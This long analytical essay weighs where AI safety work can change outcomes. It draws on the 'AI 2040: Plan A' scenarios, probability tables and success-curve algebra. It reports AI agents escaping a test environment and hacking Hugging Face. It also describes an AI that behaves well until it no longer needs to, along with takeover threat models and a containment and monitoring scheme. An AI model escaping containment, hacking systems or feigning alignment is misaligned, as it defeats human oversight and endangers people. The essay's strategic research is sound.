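# Playing to one's outs: in which AI futures can safety work still change the outcome?

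## The question and the terms it needs

People who work to prevent an AI catastrophe have to decide which futures to prepare for. They could spend a year preparing for a future in which the United States and China slow AI development together, or for one in which companies race to build the most powerful systems they can. The same work rarely suits both equally well. For example, an engineer could build devices that let foreign inspectors check what a data centre is computing. Inspectors will need those devices if the two governments sign an agreement, but otherwise probably nobody will. An engineer who joins the safety team of a racing company is preparing more for the race, though some of what she learns would also be useful under an agreement.

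To choose which future to prepare for, the engineer needs to know how probable each one is and how much her work would change the outcome in it. Even a very probable future can be a poor one to prepare for if things would turn out the same with or without the extra year.

### Catastrophe, survival and alignment

Most of the worry is about superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, defined it in August 2026 on Lawfare's *Scaling Laws* podcast as AI that is better than the best humans at everything, and also faster and cheaper. No such system exists yet. The fear is that once AI systems do the research that improves AI systems, progress could speed up sharply and lead to superintelligence. People in the field call this speed-up an intelligence explosion.

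Kokotajlo ranks loss of control as the greatest danger, followed by concentration of power, world war, the loss of jobs, and terrorists with biological weapons. A small case of lost control has already occurred. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models. Kokotajlo discussed the episode in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), where he argued that later systems with longer-term goals would fail far more ambitiously. He has in mind a catastrophe that people could not stop or undo.

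Survival here means that humanity avoids both extinction and permanent loss of control to AI. Some writers count other outcomes as disasters too. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write Kokotajlo's scenarios, gives the likely outcome of an uncontrolled intelligence explosion as "oligarchy or extinction". If a handful of company heads ruled everyone else for good, humanity would have survived by the definition used here, but Alexander would call the outcome a disaster. One author's percentage for "catastrophe" may therefore cover more outcomes than another's, so the two figures can't be compared without checking what each includes.

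Alignment is the problem of building an AI system that has the goals its makers, or people more widely, want it to have. Kokotajlo describes the hard version as making a mind that is smarter than you and shares your values. Ordinary engineering relies on testing, but he thinks testing may fail here. An AI with the wrong goals that understands its own situation could behave well until it no longer needs to, so researchers might not notice the fault until it was too late to fix. He also expects safety work to slow development, because developers may have to stop and redo work at several points on the way to superintelligence.

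### Two features that separate the worlds

In this debate, a world is one way the future might go, described only by the features that matter for the decision. Most of the relevant differences between worlds come from two features, how well people govern AI and how hard alignment is. Governance largely determines how much time and care developers can give to alignment, and the difficulty of alignment determines how much they need.

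Kokotajlo's estimates, from his interview with 80,000 Hours, show how the two interact. He thinks three months is nowhere near enough to solve alignment and a year probably isn't either. He doubts that even a decade would be enough if only humans did the research. But if people managed within that decade to build a billion honest, cooperative AI researchers of human level, each thinking a hundred times faster than a person, a solution within a few years seems plausible to him. If he is right, a race probably ends badly and a long slowdown has a fair chance of success. If alignment is much easier than he believes, a few careful months might be enough, and even a race could end well. If it is much harder, even a decade is too short. He acknowledges that views on this vary widely, and nobody has a measurement that would settle it.

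This report often refers to two kinds of world. In a well-coordinated world, the main governments and developers jointly slow or regulate the most advanced AI and can verify each other's compliance. In a poorly governed world, developers race, and safety depends on only a few people or on weak rules. Many possible futures fall between the two.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, also sorts the future coarsely, into four scenarios. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, praises the report for its breadth. It argues for beginning with the large divisions because, if you picture the future as a branching tree, the branches nearest the root carry the most probability. A plan for one narrow scenario, however detailed, prepares for something that will probably not happen.

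Other features could also be used to distinguish AI futures. Andy Masley, an early reviewer of the AI Futures Project's latest scenario, names four assumptions behind it: good global governance, difficult alignment, extremely rapid AI progress, and AI that can readily replace human work in the economy. He calls himself agnostic on all four. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes Masley in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, also quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who does not believe that superintelligence would be close to all-powerful. Mowshowitz disagrees with the sceptics but grants that anyone who expects no superintelligence soon should oppose a costly slowdown and say so plainly. Doubts about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become affect whether a person should spend the year on AI safety at all. The choice between coordinated and racing worlds matters mainly to people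 who have already decided to do so, or who think the chance of fast, powerful AI is high enough to act on.

### Five plans and the political will behind them

Political will means how much cost and delay those in charge will accept to reduce the risk. The handiest scale for it is a set of five options in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*. Axios' *First look* (2026) covered its release on 9 July 2026. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast that ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *AI 2040* recommends what governments should do, and in its story superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Thomas Larsen, who led the work, told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

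In the story, AI dominates the American presidential election of 2028, and the winner then has to pick a course. Kokotajlo went through the options on both podcasts. From fastest to slowest they are:

- Plan D, for "default": the companies race through the intelligence explosion as fast as they can, and nobody slows them down for safety.
- Plan C, "burn the lead": the United States spends its head start over China, which Kokotajlo puts at about six months, on safety measures that cost its companies a few months.
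- Plan B, "fight China": the United States slows down by a similar amount and also holds China back against its will, with anything from strict export controls to cyber-sabotage or military strikes.
- Plan A, the recommended one: the United States and China make a deal that each can verify, publish their AI research, and move towards superintelligence slowly.
- Plan S, "shut it all down": governments halt the development of advanced AI.

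Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he and his colleagues arranged the five plans by speed. The same order also ranks them fairly well by the political will they require, since a government that accepts a longer delay gives up more. Plan B fits this ranking less well because it requires willingness to enter a conflict more than patience. A president might be very willing to sabotage a rival but quite unwilling to give up any more of the American lead than under Plan C.

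Plans A and S belong to well-coordinated worlds and Plan D to poorly governed ones. Plans B and C fall in between, closer to the racing end, because the contest with China continues. Kokotajlo admits that the list has gaps. None of the five plans covers a future in which the United States slows down alone and hopes that China follows. He now thinks his team should have written more domestic regulation into the story before the deal with China, because a country with good rules at home is better placed to invite others to match them. Coordination might therefore improve one step at a time, and someone planning a year of work in 2026 can't assume that it will stay at its current level.

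### Probability, expected value and conditioning

A probability is a number for how confident someone is that something will happen. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on many different days, it should rain on about three in ten of them, and anyone can check whether it did. Nobody can check forecasts about superintelligence that way. *AI 2040* puts the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%, according to 80,000 Hours. That estimate is a considered judgement by people with a good forecasting record, but it isn't based on a run of past cases.

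The expected value of a choice is its average worth, with each possible result weighted by its probability. If a raffle has a hundred tickets and one prize of £50, each ticket has an expected value of 50 pence, although it will pay either £50 or nothing. For the engineer with a year to give, the value at stake is an increase in humanity's chance of survival. The expected value of her year is the probability of the world in which her work would help, multiplied by the size of the effect there. A large effect in an unlikely world can therefore be worth more than a tiny effect in a likely one.

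Conditioning means reasoning or planning as if some assumption were true. Suppose a family is organising a garden party. "If it stays dry, the guests will almost certainly enjoy themselves" is a conditional judgement, and it can be correct whatever the forecast is. But if the family decides not to hire a tent, they are planning as if the day will be dry. That is a mistake if rain is likely, even if the conditional judgement is correct.

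Plan A illustrates both uses. Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if Plan A happens, a conditional probability that leaves an 85% chance of avoiding total catastrophe in that world. As a rough illustration, multiplying that 85% by the 5–20% chance of Plan A happening gives a 4–17% chance that Plan A happens and total catastrophe is avoided. Only the 85% figure sounds reassuring, although both results reflect the same beliefs.

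The scenario also deliberately assumes that the American government follows the recommended plan, while every other country, as Alexander explains, had to behave believably and cheat when cheating would benefit it. This makes it possible to test whether the plan would hold up if someone tried it, an exercise called scenario scrutiny. It gives no reason to think that the government will cooperate, and a reader who planned a career as though it will would be unprepared if it didn't.

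### Three candidate answers

One answer is that safety work matters most in well-coordinated worlds. According to Kokotajlo, alignment research mainly lacks time, and coordination provides it, so a year of work in those worlds has a chance to become something developers use. This answer also covers work that makes coordination more likely, such as the inspection devices.

Others would spend the year on poorly governed worlds. If Plan A has a 5–20% chance, everything else has 80–95%. A shutdown would account for some of that, but much of it is racing in one form or another. Mowshowitz thinks the world is mostly still on Plan D. A racing company may also have very few people working on safety, so one more could noticeably change what it does.

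It's also possible that effort matters little in either, because in most of those worlds the outcome, good or bad, is already settled. In some, alignment turns out to be easy enough that people survive without further safety work. *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, an essay that predates the AI Futures Project's scenarios, claims that humanity has a "nontrivial chance" of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field devoted to preventing one stops growing and makes no surprising discoveries. It also says that this chance is obviously not good enough and that further work can raise it.

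In other worlds alignment is so hard that even good governance doesn't save anyone. Mowshowitz calls it a strong objection to Plan A that "There aren't enough worlds where this turns losses into wins". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Mowshowitz quotes, doubts that Plan A would work as written and expects humans and AIs who work on alignment together to settle on wrong answers. His hope is that the attempt might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S. People who accept this third answer look for narrow chances like this one, in the limited set of worlds whose outcome is still open.

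When that set looks small, success looks unlikely, and people disagree about how to work in that situation. Two phrases for ways to do it, "death with dignity" and "playing to your outs", date from April 2022.

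## How to calculate where effort changes the odds

The engineer can compare working on inspection devices with joining a racing company's safety team if she measures both in the same unit. The obvious unit is humanity's overall chance of survival.

### Total survival and the two ways to raise it

Start with a list of worlds that covers every way the future might go, without overlaps. Each world has a probability, *P*, and a survival chance, *s*, meaning the chance that humanity survives if that world comes about. Multiply the two for each world, add up the results, and you have the overall chance of survival:

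*S* = *P*₁*s*₁ + *P*₂*s*₂ + *P*₃*s*₃ + …

Suppose there are only two possible worlds. The coordinated world has a probability of 10% and a survival chance of 85%, in line with Kokotajlo's estimate for Plan A. The uncoordinated world has a probability of 90% and a survival chance of 40% (the 40% is invented for this example). The probability of coordination followed by survival is then 8.5%, and the probability of survival without coordination is 36%, so humanity's overall chance of survival is 44.5%.

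One way to raise that total is to improve the odds of survival within one world. If safety work raises the chance of survival in the uncoordinated world from 40% to 41%, the total rises by only 0.9 percentage points, because that world has a 90% chance of coming about. In general, raising the chance of survival by Δ*s* in a world of probability *P* adds *P* × Δ*s* to the total.

The other way is to make the better world more likely while leaving both survival chances unchanged. The probabilities of the two worlds add up to 100%, so each percentage point added to the coordinated world comes out of the uncoordinated one. For that point, the chance of survival rises from 40% to 85%, which raises the total chance by 0.45 points. In general, moving Δ*P* from world B to world A adds Δ*P* × (*s*A − *s*B), so the gain would be zero if coordination made no difference to survival.

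The subtraction assumes that the extra point goes to a coordinated world as safe as the average one. That may be too generous, because a treaty that only just gets signed could well be weaker than one that was always likely. If so, the gain is smaller than 0.45.

The two routes also interact slightly. Raising survival in the uncoordinated world to 41% shrinks the gap, so a point of coordination adds 0.44 instead of 0.45. This hardly matters for small changes, but if safety teams made racing fairly safe, coordination would add much less to the odds of survival.

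On these figures, raising the chance of survival in the uncoordinated world by one percentage point improves the overall odds of survival twice as much as making the coordinated world one percentage point more likely. The engineer also needs to estimate how much a year of work would raise each probability, because it might raise one far more than the other.

### Savable probability

A world's savable probability is the chance that it comes about multiplied by how much feasible effort could raise the chance of survival in it. Suppose all feasible safety work would raise the chance of survival from 40% to 55% in the uncoordinated world and from 85% to 95% in the coordinated one. The savable probability is then 13.5 points in the uncoordinated world (90% × 15 points) and 1 point in the coordinated one (10% × 10 points). Even perfect safety work inside the coordinated world could add only 1.5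 points, because that world is unlikely to come about and mostly goes well if it does. On figures like these, the case for coordination has to rest mainly on making the coordinated world more likely.

The less likely world can still be the better one to prepare for. *Planning 80,000 hours at the plausible end of the world*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with invented numbers. A short sprint of work is worth 5 units if powerful AI arrives soon and nothing if it arrives later, while patient investment in the field is worth 50 units if it arrives later and nothing if it arrives soon. A person who is 80% sure of an early arrival therefore expects 4 units from the sprint and 10 from the investment. The essay puts the threshold at about 91% confidence, above which the sprint is the better bet. If the ratio between the payoffs were smaller than ten to one, the threshold would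 be lower.

How much effort is feasible depends on who is making it. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a Forethought research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, compares scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They use "leverage" to mean the impact a strategy would have if a given scenario came about, however likely that scenario is. They think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once probably have most leverage over AI takeover in the 2027 scenario. Funders probably have more in the 2035 scenario, because new organisations take years to absorb large sums. So two people could agree on how likely each scenario is and still have good reason to prepare for different ones.

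The same note multiplies each cut in takeover risk by the value of the future it would save. MacAskill and Taylor estimate that a future without AI takeover is worth 30–50% more on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 one, so a cut of 1 percentage point on the 2035 timeline would do as much good as a cut of up to about 1.5 points on the 2027 one. Their estimates are tentative, and they say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have changed the order.

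The sum for total survival leaves this value out, and including it could change the answer in the two-world example. Suppose survival in the uncoordinated world were worth half as much as in the coordinated one, perhaps because it often meant the oligarchy that Alexander fears. Moving a point of probability to coordination would add the equivalent of 0.65 points of good survival, while raising uncoordinated survival by a point would add 0.45. This reverses the order of the two options, although the chance of survival in each world is unchanged. The figures below count only survival.

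Savable probability also differs from marginal value, which is what the next unit of effort adds. The 13.5 savable points are what everyone who could work on the problem might save together, while the engineer has one year to contribute. *Expected impact of a career in AI safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gave alignment researchers a 10% chance of averting disaster in the scenarios where their work mattered, then divided that by the expected number of researchers. This treated the average contribution as the marginal one, but a commenter pointed out that 500 researchers probably have much more than half the chance that 1,000 would have. Suppose, for illustration, that the first 500 supplied 7 of the 10 points. Each of them would contribute 0.014 points on average, and each of the next 500 would contribute 0.006. A newcomer who used the overall average of 0.01 would overrate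 the effect of joining.

### The logistic success curve

To estimate her marginal value, the engineer has to know how much a little more effort changes the chance of survival in a given world. The usual picture of this comes from *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), a dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

In the story, Amber has invested in a company that wants to send drones around poor countries to buy and sell goods. Mr Topaz, who runs the project, sees no need to plan for people who might trick the drones into handing over money. Amber asks Coral, a security expert, to advise him, because she thinks even raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would be very valuable. Coral answers that the chance of success rarely rises that way, because "The distances are measured in multiplicative odds, not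 additive percentage points." If the odds against Topaz start at 1,000,000 to 1 and tactful advice makes success five times as likely, they fall to 200,000 to 1, and his chance still rounds to 0.0%. Coral would feel differently about a project with a 15% chance, where it could make sense to look for ways to reach 30% or even 80%.

If the same effort multiplies the odds of success by five for each of her two projects, their gains are very different. A 15% chance means odds of 3 to 17, which become 15 to 17, or a chance of about 47%. The better project gains about 32 percentage points, while Topaz's gains 0.0004 percentage points, roughly 80,000 times less.

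Coral also suggests to Amber that someone other than Topaz should build the drones. In the two-world example, she has given up on raising the odds inside the bad world and wants to make a better one more likely. She doesn't think that would be easy either. Investors who can't recognise security skill would probably put someone like Topaz in charge of the new company, and the added competition would make everyone rush.

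Finding the slope of the curve takes only a little algebra. A survival chance *s* corresponds to odds of *s*/(1 − *s*), and the logarithm of the odds is called the log-odds. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so multiplying the odds by five adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the starting odds. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (athowes, 2021) describes the log-odds scale as stretching out the probabilities near zero and one. This section uses log-odds only to find the slope, although some people treat them as a goal in themselves.

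Suppose each unit of effort adds a fixed amount *k* to the log-odds, which are ln *s* − ln(1 − *s*). When *s* changes slightly, the log-odds change by 1/*s* + 1/(1 − *s*) times as much, and that sum simplifies to 1/[*s*(1 − *s*)]. Turned round, a small change in the log-odds changes *s* by *s*(1 − *s*) times as much. So:

gain in survival per unit of effort = *k* × *s*(1 − *s*)

The factor *s*(1 − *s*) is largest when *s* is 50%, where it equals 0.25. It is 0.24 at 40%, about 0.13 at 15% or 85%, and about 0.02 at 2%. Plotting survival against effort gives an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at both ends and steepest in the middle.

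Survival would follow a curve like this if alignment research had to reach some threshold of quality, with effort raising its average quality and luck moving the result up or down. A little more effort would often change the outcome when the average is close to the threshold, but rarely when it is far below, because then only extreme luck would be enough. The curve is exactly logistic if luck follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped like the more familiar normal distribution. At a 2% chance of survival, the logistic curve is about one-twelfth as steep as at 40%, while a normal distribution makes it about one-eighth as steep. The general shape is the same under either assumption, but the factor of twelve is only a rough guide because it depends on the distribution.

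### Effort that does not follow the curve

Coral says only that there is "often" a logistic curve. The exceptions matter because they can make a low chance of survival more or less hopeless than it looks.

One exception is a plan that lacks a necessary part. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* lists eight conditions on which Google's safety plan of April 2025 depends, and if any one of them fails, the whole plan fails. Suppose a plan has eight independent conditions, seven of them 95% likely to hold and the last only 5% likely. The plan has about a 3.5% chance of working. Making the seven strong conditions certain would raise that only to 5%, while raising the weak one from 5% to 50% would raise it to about 35%. So in a world with a 3.5% chance of survival, the few people who can supply the missing part could improve the odds substantially, even if most people working on the problem could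 barely change them.

Researchers may not know which part is missing. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) presents an economic model of a problem-solver who thinks up approaches of unknown quality and divides a fixed budget of effort among them. Only effort on a good approach can succeed, at a rate that depends on how hard the problem is. A run of failures may mean that the approach is bad or that the problem is hard, and the problem-solver can't immediately tell which. If an alignment approach is bad, more work on it doesn't improve the odds of survival, whatever the value of *s*(1 − *s*), and the useful effort is the search for another approach.

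A survival chance of 50% can mislead in the opposite way, by making extra work look useful when it isn't. Suppose alignment is either so easy that everyone survives or so hard that nobody does, and the two are equally likely. The survival chance is 50%, where the logistic curve is steepest, but extra work changes nothing. The 50% comes only from uncertainty about which case is real. The slope formula applies when effort could change the outcome, so a forecaster should separate the two cases before using it.

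Ignorance can also produce a different curve. In a series of posts for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that when people have very little idea how hard a problem is, the expected benefits of working on it should often grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources invested, so that each doubling adds about the same benefit.

For example, suppose a solution might take anything from 1,000 to 1,024,000 researcher-years, and each doubling is equally likely to be the one that succeeds. There are ten doublings, so each adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success. The first doubling takes 1,000 researcher-years and the last takes 512,000. A year of work therefore raises the chance of success most just after the first 1,000 researcher-years, when that chance is lowest. On a logistic curve, a year of work adds very little when the chance of success is low.

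The choice between the two shapes matters most for a world where few people have worked on safety. If its chance of survival is low because the problem is known to be far too hard to solve, the flat end of Yudkowsky's logistic curve seems the better guide. Cotton-Barratt's model gives more reason for hope if the chance is low because hardly anyone has tried and nobody knows how hard the problem is. Yudkowsky's curve rests on his judgement of how difficult projects go, and Cotton-Barratt's on a way of distributing probability when evidence is scarce, so neither comes from data on AI safety.

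### The same two worlds with a 2% chance

If survival in the illustration's uncoordinated world falls from 40% to 2% and everything else stays the same, total survival drops from 44.5% to 10.3%. Moving one percentage point of probability to coordination then adds 0.83 percentage points to total survival, instead of 0.45.

Raising uncoordinated survival by one point still adds 0.9, slightly more than the move to coordination, but that point is now harder to get. On a logistic curve, the slope is proportional to 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 in the original example and 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196 in the new one, so the curve is about twelve times flatter. The same effort that raised survival from 40% to 41% now raises it from 2% to about 2.08%.

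The table compares the two versions. All figures are illustrative, and gains are in percentage points of total survival. "The push" means the amount of work that would raise survival from 40% to 41%.

| | Uncoordinated survival 40% | Uncoordinated survival 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Total survival | 44.5% | 10.3% |
| Gain from moving one point of probability to coordination | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| Gain from one more point of uncoordinated survival | 0.90 | 0.90 |
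| Gain from the push in the uncoordinated world | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| Gain from the push in the coordinated world | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Share of surviving futures that are uncoordinated | 81% | 17% |

The gains from one point of each kind differ only modestly between the two versions, but the gain from the push differs much more. Work inside the uncoordinated world has lost more than nine-tenths of its value, and the value of moving probability away from that world has nearly doubled.

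### Where the survivors are

The last row of the table describes the futures in which humanity survives. In the first version, the uncoordinated world accounts for 36 of the 44.5 points of survival, or about 81%. In the second, it accounts for 1.8 of 10.3, or about 17%. Someone who learned only that humanity had survived would guess that the world had been uncoordinated in the first version and coordinated in the second.

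In *When you plan according to your AI timelines*, Jeffrey Ladish (2023) gives extra planning weight to the median future in which humanity survives. He thinks that in more than 80% of the worlds where people succeed in building aligned AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities), they will have gained more than five extra years, either by agreeing to hold off or by using a limited AI to negotiate for time. He therefore plans on longer timelines for some purposes, but still treats the work as urgent.

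If the extra years cause the survival, as he believes they do, his estimate is useful evidence that buying time is worth doing. But knowing where the survivors are isn't enough to decide where to put effort, because a world may contain many survivors who would have been fine anyway. Similarly, a party that wants to win an election sends its volunteers to close races rather than to districts it already wins easily, even if most of its voters live in those districts.

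Looking for survivors is a good shortcut when survival is unlikely in every world. By the slope formula, if the same push is available everywhere, its value in a world is proportional to *P* × *s*(1 − *s*). When *s* is small in every world, 1 − *s* is close to 1, so the value is nearly *P* × *s*, the probability that we are in that world and survive. A pessimist who accepts the logistic curve should therefore focus on the worlds that hold most of the probability of survival. When survival is likely in every world, *s* is close to 1 and the value is nearly *P* × (1 − *s*), so an optimist should focus on the worlds that hold most of the probability of failure.

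Oscar Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, describes both habits without the algebra. People who think doom is unlikely may expect most of the risk to come from unusually short timelines and so focus on those, which he calls "firefighting". Those who think doom is very likely may expect survival mainly on long timelines and focus there instead. He connects the second group's reasoning with the logistic success curve. He tentatively recommends planning for timelines somewhat shorter than the median.

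Neither shortcut is reliable when one world is hopeful and another nearly hopeless, as in the 2% version. Only 17% of surviving futures in that version are uncoordinated, yet the push adds slightly more in the uncoordinated world (0.07 points) than in the coordinated one (0.05), because the uncoordinated world is nine times as likely. Coordination is attractive in that version because of the gain from making it more likely. Someone who saw that most surviving futures are coordinated, and so chose safety work that helps only after a treaty, would have picked the least valuable option in the table.

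Counting only the futures that avoid takeover is right, though, for work that improves those futures. Forethought's note separates this work, which includes preventing coups that use AI, from work that reduces the risk of takeover. Such improvements do good only if humanity keeps control, so MacAskill and Taylor multiply their value by the default chance that it does. They therefore tentatively favour the longest timelines for this work, while favouring shorter ones for preventing takeover.

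### What each kind of point costs

To choose between coordination and safety work in a race, the engineer needs to know the gains in the table and how much effort each one takes. At 40% survival, using coordination to move a point of probability is the better choice only if it takes less than half as much effort as the safety push. At 2%, it is the better choice unless it takes more than about eleven times as much. Using a normal distribution instead of a logistic one lowers that last limit to about seven times, which leaves the conclusion much the same.

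Coordination has its own success curve, which affects how much a given amount of work improves the chance of a deal. If that chance is 10%, the slope is proportional to 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, well below the 0.25 it would reach at an even chance. Suppose the engineer could improve either the odds of coordination or the odds of survival without it by the same small proportion for the same amount of work. Using the other illustrative figures, the two choices are equally valuable when the default chance of survival without coordination is about 8%. Below that, she should work on coordination, and above it, on safety during the race.

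The dividing line moves a long way if the two kinds of work take different amounts of effort. It would fall to about 3% if improving the odds of coordination took three times as much effort, and rise to about 24% if it took a third as much. Nobody knows either amount nearly that precisely. The amounts may also be quite different for an engineer who has already built inspection hardware than for a colleague who has spent ten years on alignment research.

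A single figure for the overall chance of catastrophe, which people in the field call p(doom), won't settle the choice. Someone who gives coordination a 51% chance and survival without it a 2% chance also arrives at a total survival chance of roughly 44.5%. But for that person, raising the chance of coordination by one percentage point adds 0.83 points to the chance of survival, nearly twice as much as in the original example. *Precise P(doom) isn’t very important for prioritization or strategy* argues the claim in its title, and on these figures small changes in the total do matter little. One critic objects that such forecasts can determine whether an action helps at all, for example when a government weighs racing for AGI against the risk of an accidental catastrophe. The two-world example partly supports the critic, because the estimate of survival without coordination has to be accurate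 to within a few points when it is near the dividing line. Elsewhere a rough figure is enough.

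## The case for working towards well-coordinated worlds

The argument for working towards coordination has three premises. The first is that humanity is much more likely to survive in a well-coordinated world than in the likely alternatives. The second is that such a world has a real chance of coming about. The third is that work people can do now would either raise that chance or help governments and researchers make better use of the time coordination gives them. Anyone who rejects one of these premises has little reason to work on coordination projects such as inspection devices.

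### The authors' odds

Most of the available numbers come from the people who wrote *AI 2040: Plan A*. The two best known are a 5–20% chance that Plan A or something like it happens and a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. Both appear in the summary of Kokotajlo's July interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) wrote for 80,000 Hours. Kokotajlo compares taking that risk to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but he still recommends the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse.

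A supplement to the scenario, by co-author Eli Lifland, compares the plans. Hamamoto (2026) relays the supplement's estimates in *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide for business readers. Plan C+ in the table is a variant of Plan C in which the extra time comes from domestic regulation instead of a company's own restraint.

| Plan | Chance that it happens | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over |
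|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3–15% | 72% | 42% | about 6 years |
| B | 8–15% | 50% | 25% | 2–3 years |
| C+ | 8–25% | 45% | 25% | about 1.5 years |
| C | 10–20% | 40% | 20% | about 1.1 years |
| D | 25–50% | 25% | 10% | about 1 year |

The column for the chance that each plan happens gives the range of five authors' estimates. The other columns are Lifland's medians, assuming someone attempts the plan from early 2029. He is "very much not confident" in the exact values, but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. Plan S has no row because the authors counted it under "other". The 3–15% for Plan A is a little lower than the 5–20% from the interview, probably because the interview figure includes similar plans.

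By Lifland's figures, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A adds 0.47 points to the chance of avoiding a takeover. That may overstate the gain, because the added probability might not come from Plan D. A president who is nearly persuaded to make a deal with China would probably not race at full speed if the deal fell through. She would be more likely to regulate at home, in which case each point moved to Plan A would add 0.27 points.

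Estimates of the gain also vary by author. All of them put the chance of avoiding a takeover under Plan A between 70% and 81%. Under Plan D, Kokotajlo puts it at 10% and his co-author Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, at 55%. The difference between the two plans is therefore at least 60 points for Kokotajlo and at most 26 for Greenblatt. They disagree much more about how dangerous the race is than about how safe coordination would be. In an earlier post, Greenblatt (2025) used a different set of lettered plans and estimated a 7% risk of takeover with ten years of strong international cooperation, compared with 75% if almost nobody made a dedicated effort.

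Kokotajlo has since become slightly more hopeful. On Lawfare's podcast, recorded on 3 August 2026, the host read out the odds he had revised after the Hugging Face hack, and Kokotajlo didn't dispute them. Plan A had risen from 15% to 18%, and Plan D had fallen from 30% to 20%. If the totals still add up to 100%, only three of the ten points Plan D lost went to Plan A. The other seven must have gone to smaller slowdowns, sabotage, a shutdown or something not on the list, so a scare that puts people off racing doesn't necessarily lead them to a deal.

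### How the slowdown is meant to lower the risk

The deal in the scenario starts with hardware. Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* that only a few companies can design advanced AI chips and only a few factories can make them, nearly all in the United States, China or places closely tied to one of the two. He says inspectors could trace about 98.5% of existing chips, and each country could then audit the data centres that hold the other's chips. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the first verification hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and equipping each new data centre might add 0.1–1% to its price.

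In the story, the two countries pause all new training in 2029 while they set this up, but people can keep using existing models. Research resumes in 2030 in data centres whose activity is public. Other data centres only serve customers, whose conversations stay private. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that engineers could limit the bandwidth between chips in the customer-only data centres, which would make training a new model there extremely inefficient.

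Publishing the research lets outside scientists look for faults in how each model was trained. It should also weaken the motive to race, since a company gains much less from a better algorithm if its competitors can read about it. Another reason for openness is that it lets more companies and countries catch up, so that no single one ends up in control.

Around 2035, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, the countries stop making it more capable. Alexander thinks people could still contain AIs at that level even if some had the wrong goals. The AIs would work in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying one out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would watch them and report anything suspicious to human monitors. Researchers would first use the contained AIs to build AIs they could trust more, then put enormous numbers of those to work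 on alignment. If alignment still isn't solved by 2040, the plan allows the pause to continue.

Kokotajlo also expects that no developer can make AI safe without spending extra time or resources. A car maker who spends nothing on safety can't build a safe car, because seat belts and airbags cost money. Similarly, an aligned AI may need longer training or extra checks, and a company going at maximum speed has no time for them. Lifland's supplement, as Hamamoto reports, gives a sense of how much more safety work the slowdown would allow, with a million researcher-years under Plan A and 200 under Plan D.

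Alexander gives several reasons not to stretch the slowdown over fifty years. Arms-control treaties tend to lapse. The START agreements between Washington and Moscow held for a few decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A secret project using the untraced 1.5% of chips might reach dangerous capabilities in a little over a decade. Chips and algorithms will also keep improving, until people can train a dangerous AI on hardware too small for inspectors to find.

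A deal that collapses early could leave the world worse off than if nobody had signed it. Under Plan A, the world keeps building data centres. Kokotajlo estimates that ten times as much computing power would make AI research about three times faster, and a hundred times as much would make it about ten times faster. A race that restarted after a few years would therefore be much faster than the one the deal had stopped. Tom Davidson of Forethought calls the accumulated chips "dry tinder". Bayesian Investor's *Plan A, by AI-2040* (2026) quotes Davidson's worry that a world with a default extinction risk of 10%, and too little computing power for a fast intelligence explosion, could end up with such an explosion and a far higher risk.

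Plan A's answer is to make the new data centres easy to destroy. Both countries would hold kill switches. China could also build its data centres in Canada, and the United States could build its own in Mongolia. Each country could then quickly seize the other's data centres, and the owner would destroy its chips before they were taken. Bayesian Investor is less worried than Davidson, because everything researchers learned about alignment during the deal would make a later race less dangerous. This argument is stronger if the deal breaks down in 2038 than if it breaks down in 2032, because the chips accumulate from the start but much of the alignment work in the scenario comes after 2035.

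Some readers doubt that the deal would slow research as much as the AI Futures Project hopes. In the LessWrong discussion of the project's announcement, one commenter imagines an Indian company publishing a vague account of a new technique, and American regulators with a staff of 200 spending months asking about it while everyone else copies the idea. He doesn't think regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two this way, and he trusts governments much more to control physical things such as chips and factories.

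### Too few losses turned into wins

For Plan A to be worthwhile, alignment has to be hard enough that a race would probably fail, but easy enough that people can solve it before the deal breaks down. Mowshowitz accepts this condition but leaves open whether enough futures meet it. By Lifland's estimates, many do. If Plan A saves every future that Plan D would save, 47 in every 100 futures are lost under Plan D but saved under Plan A.

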